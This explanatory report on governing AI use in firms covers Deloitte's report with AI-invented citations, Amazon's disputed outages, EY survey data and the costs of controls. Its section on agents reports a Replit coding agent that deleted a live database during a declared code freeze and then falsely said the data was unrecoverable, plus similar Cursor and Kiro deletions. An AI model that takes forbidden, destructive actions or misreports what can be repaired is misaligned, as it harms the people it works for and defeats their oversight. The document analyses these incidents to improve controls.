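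In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to check whether the computer system behind its welfare compliance rules worked as intended. The department agreed to let Deloitte use specific AI tools to analyze the system's code. Deloitte's staff also used generative AI to complete and format citations and summarize a court case. This use was assistive because Deloitte's staff were responsible for the report.

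The final report, dated July 2025, cited two books that their supposed author never wrote. A welfare academic noticed and contacted a journalist. Deloitte confirmed that the AI tools had probably contributed to the errors and acknowledged that it had not followed its own policy on telling clients about AI use. It refunded over 97,000 Australian dollars, according to CFO Dive. That was about 22% of the contract's original value of about 440,000.

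Deloitte's chief risk officer directed a review, which corrected the citations and the case summary. Deloitte maintained in its letter to the department that the corrections did not affect its findings or recommendations.

If staff had followed the disclosure policy, the department could have asked how they checked the AI's work, but someone would still have had to look up each source to correct the citations. Suppose the report had 150 references, each took three minutes to check, and the checker cost 300 dollars an hour (invented figures). The check would have cost 2,250 dollars, so it would have been worth doing if the chance of losing the final payment was above about 2.3%.

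That check would almost certainly have caught the invented books. The report also cited a real article under the wrong title and, according to the complaint, in support of a claim the article argues against. The check might have missed this error, because the checker would have had to read the article to catch it. Workers in Beck and colleagues' experiment caught few errors that required this kind of understanding.

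The department had assessed a business case for using AI on the code. The problem came from formatting citations, which probably seemed too minor to assess.

### Amazon's disputed outages

Amazon's shopping website had several serious outages in one week of March 2026. In the longest, millions of customers could not check out, open their accounts or see prices for six hours, according to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*. An internal briefing note described a "trend of incidents" in recent months and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors, Ars Technica reported in *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026).

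Amazon disputes much of this account. It told Fortune (2026) that only one of the incidents was related to AI and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed wrong advice that an agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki, according to Amazon's statement in Retail Gazette's *Amazon reviews AI processes after website outages disrupt shoppers*. The AI-related incident may not have been the six-hour outage.

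This was a failure of assistive use if Amazon is right, but of reviewed use if AI prepared changes that engineers then approved. Amazon also denies the report in eWeek's *Amazon’s AI-Written Code Keeps Breaking Its Own Website* that junior and mid-level engineers now need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. But it has started a 90-day "code safety reset" and may add what it calls "controlled friction" for AI-assisted changes to critical systems, according to Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*.

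A rule about AI-written code would not have covered the incident as Amazon describes it, because a person made the change. Senior approval would have helped only if the senior engineer knew that the wiki was out of date. Showing the source and its date beside the advice, so the engineer could judge the advice, would probably have been more useful. Releasing the change to a small share of customers first, with an automatic way to reverse it, would have limited the damage regardless of who wrote the code.

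If ProPublica's disputed account is right, doctors signed Cigna's bulk refusals after an average of about a second each, which is a clearer failure of reviewed use. The losses fell on patients whose valid claims Cigna refused, and nobody has published a reliable total. A minimum review time, or an alert when doctors signed refusals too quickly, would probably have exposed the problem early.

### Agents that deleted live systems

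In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr.AI, spent 12 days building software with a coding agent from the company Replit. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, but the agent deleted the live database anyway. The freeze was only an instruction and didn't block the agent's access to the database, so the agent could still act on its own while Lemkin believed that nothing could change without permission.

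The agent also told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, but he recovered it manually, according to Fortune (2025). The lasting loss was therefore mostly time. A firm should check the backup system itself to find out what can be restored, because an agent that has just made a serious mistake may also be wrong about how to repair it.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation, according to NDTV. Replit began automatically separating development databases from live ones, improved its rollback systems, and built a mode in which the agent can only plan. Separating the databases would almost certainly have prevented this loss, because an agent working on the development copy could not have reached the live data.

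In April 2026, the coding agent Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds, according to *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026). Even OpenAI's central shutdown system, which stops a model within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, would have been too slow. The agent must have had access that let it delete the database, with no approval step that stopped it. Removing that access, or requiring a person to approve the deletion, would probably have saved the database.

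eWeek reports that Amazon's cloud business had a similar problem in December 2025, when its Kiro tool deleted and recreated an entire coding environment and a 13-hour outage followed.

In the Replit case, the best remedy restricted what the agent could access without reducing its autonomy. The agent could still work for hours without approval, as long as it worked on a copy of the database. Requiring a person to approve every step would take much more staff time, and the experiments on human review suggest that it might not protect the firm as well.

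*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, collects 188 cases in which agents caused damage without any attacker. Cyera sells protection against such damage, but the larger problem is that a count of failures can't give a failure rate. Agents would be very dangerous if the 188 failures came from 1,000 agents, but failures would be rare if they came from a million. Public cases also leave out the deletions that a control blocked, and once a failure has happened, it is easy to name the control that would have stopped it.

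### Firms with and without connected controls

A survey can include firms that avoided trouble. In December 2026, EY and the research firm Oxford Economics published a survey of 1,754 senior business and government leaders in 25 countries, according to GameBusiness.jp's *AIエージェントの問題やニアミス、99％の組織が経験* (2026).

EconoTimes reports that 41% of these organizations let agents make or approve material business decisions, 21% let them initiate financial transactions, and 19% let them sign and execute contracts. Only 6% had what EY calls an "agentic chain of control", meaning they could monitor most or all of their agents, detect problems and recover from them. Separately, 65% said they could halt an agent or revoke its access immediately, and 52% used real-time oversight for most or all agents.

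At least 35% of organizations therefore let agents make material decisions without EY's full set of controls. Some of them may still match their controls to the risk. Suppose a firm has 100 agents, ten of which can move money, and it controls those ten very well and the other 90 lightly. It has matched its controls to the risk, but it falls outside EY's 6% because most of its agents lack the full set of controls. Because EY measures how broadly firms apply controls, its survey can't show whether matching works.

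The organizations with EY's full set of controls reported better results, as the table shows.

| What respondents reported | With the full set | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Prevented every incorrect agent action from taking effect (only organizations that had seen one) | 77% | 62% |
| Willing to let agents handle financial transactions without prior human approval | 54% | 33% |
| Willing to let agents handle regulatory filings without prior human approval | 46% | 24% |
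| Named time or cost savings on tasks as a leading benefit | 64% | 39% |
| Put efficiency gains into new products, services or business models | 60% | 50% |
| Put efficiency gains into technology or business transformation | 65% | 53% |

The first column covers only about 105 organizations (6% of 1,754). With groups of this size, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about ten points, so it is unlikely to explain the 25-point gap in savings. The ten-point gap for new products is borderline.

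The first row comes closest to measuring prevention, but its figures depend heavily on how many errors each organization had. Suppose every organization stops 95% of its agents' errors. One with five errors has a 77% chance of stopping them all, and one with nine has a 63% chance. These percentages nearly match the survey's figures, even though the controls in this example are equally good. Poor monitoring could also hide a real difference, because an organization that never notices an error taking effect can sincerely report that it prevented them all.

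In EY's survey, 99% of respondents reported at least one problem or near miss with an AI agent in the previous year that required someone to intervene or repair something. EY did not measure severity, so a deleted database counts the same as a misaddressed email.

In their answers about approval, organizations with connected controls were more willing to let agents act alone, which would make sense if limits and monitoring can replace approval. If these organizations do give their agents more autonomy, they take on more risk, so a simple comparison of losses could make their controls look less effective than they are.

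EY's 2025 survey of 975 senior executives at organizations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue also linked governance to business results. Respondents whose firms monitored AI in real time were 34% more likely to report improved revenue growth and 65% more likely to report improved cost savings. These figures are relative, so if 35% of respondents at firms without real-time monitoring reported improved savings, for example, about 58% of those at firms with it would.

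In the same survey, 99% of organizations reported financial losses from AI-related risks, and 64% had lost more than $1 million. EY put the average loss at $4.4 million, which it called a conservative estimate. But EY didn't compare losses between firms with and without monitoring, only revenue and savings, so the results don't show whether monitored firms lost less. The most common risks were breaches of AI regulations, setbacks to sustainability goals and biased outputs, which are quite different from an agent paying the wrong refund.

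### Why the links don't show cause

Well-run firms may have both better controls and better results, which could make the controls look effective even if they aren't. Suppose, as an invented example, that 200 of 1,000 firms are well run, and that 70% of those report savings, compared with 35% of the other 800. Suppose also that half of the well-run firms have the controls, compared with 5% of the others, and that the controls make no difference to savings. Then 60% of firms with the controls would report savings, compared with 39% of firms without them.

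Of the 140 firms with controls, 84 (60%) report savings, compared with 336 (39%) of the 860 without. Although these controls achieved nothing, the gap is 21 points, close to the 25 in EY's survey.

Savings could also lead to controls, since a firm that has saved money with agents can afford to monitor them. Experience could explain both, since a firm that has used agents for three years has had more time to find savings and build controls.

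Respondents also estimate the results themselves, and an executive who argued for a monitoring system has a reason to believe that it was worthwhile. Firms that name savings as a leading benefit may still have saved very little, if they gained even less in other ways.

Some executives may not know which controls they need. When EY asked executives in 2025 to match controls to five AI risks, they chose correctly only 12% of the time on average. Chief risk officers averaged 11%. Executives' reports of how well their own controls work may therefore be unreliable.

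EY could get more precise answers by asking how much money agents' errors cost, how many actions the agents took, and whether each loss came from assistive, reviewed or automated use. But those answers would still not separate the effect of the controls from that of good management.

### What controls cost

A control that prevents losses can still do more harm than good, most visibly by causing delays. EconoTimes reported that 75% of respondents to an IBM survey said governance, risk or compliance had delayed AI-driven action. Some of those delays may have prevented losses.

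In December 2026, EY reported that senior US leaders accept higher overhead and slower rollouts to govern autonomous systems, protect data and depend less on a single vendor. Most technology leaders in EY's March poll put speed first, but that poll covered a different group and offered different choices, so the two surveys don't show that executives changed their minds.

Having clerks approve all 1,000 daily refunds costs the retailer 400 dollars a day, so waiting 12 weeks for permission to automate costs 33,600 dollars. The fault from the earlier examples, which loses 800 dollars a day, would have to run for 42 days to cost as much. A two-week review costs 5,600 dollars, the same as one week of the fault, and is much easier to justify. This estimate leaves out customers whom the agent wrongly refuses, and counting them might justify a longer review.

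Abandoned uses are harder to count. A retailer has records of the refunds its agent got wrong, but it has no record of the money it would have saved with an agent it never launched. Some abandoned projects were dangerous, while others were only tedious to get approved. Gartner's forecast that firms will demote or decommission agents concerns a different cost, since those firms would have paid to build the agents before discovering the governance gaps.

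Controls also take up staff time after launch. The savings on tasks reported in the survey may not account for the cost of the people who watch the agents, answer alerts and repair mistakes. A firm could save 1,000 hours of clerks' work but spend 600 hours on monitoring, and its managers might still name the 1,000 hours as the leading benefit.

### A study that could show cause

A firm could test new approval rules with a stepped-wedge trial, which introduces them to similar teams at different times. Suppose the retailer has 24 refund teams that use the same agent, and clerks approve every refund. Each month, the retailer picks four teams at random and moves them to automated payments with a cap and an alert, until every team has switched after six months.

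Each month, the retailer compares the teams that have switched with those still waiting. Christmas returns and a vendor's model update would affect both groups, so the retailer wouldn't mistake either for an effect of the new rules. Because the order is random, the best-managed teams don't all switch first, as they might if managers could volunteer.

Auditors should check a random sample of refunds and refusals from every team without knowing which rules applied. Counting complaints or alerts would be misleading, because the teams with alerts would discover more of their errors. The auditors would need to check about 2,300 refunds under each set of rules to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 2% to 1%. They would need more in practice, because refunds handled by the same team tend to resemble one another. They should also record the money lost, the hours worked and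 how long customers waited.

Such a trial could measure frequent, small errors, but it would probably miss a disaster that happens once in several years. To test the rules against rare disasters, the retailer could plant dangerous requests, such as a command to refund every order, and count how many each set of rules stops. These requests would have the same safeguard as the wrong refunds the retailer plants to test its clerks.

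This would show whether a cap and an alert can replace approval at a refund desk. To test matching itself, the retailer would need to compare it with uniform controls across many kinds of use. It could randomly assign half its departments to put every AI use through the same review and the other half to match the review to each use's autonomy. Both groups would get the same number of staff hours for review. The retailer should also count the uses each department abandons, because a department that launches half as many agents will probably lose less money to them whatever its rules are.
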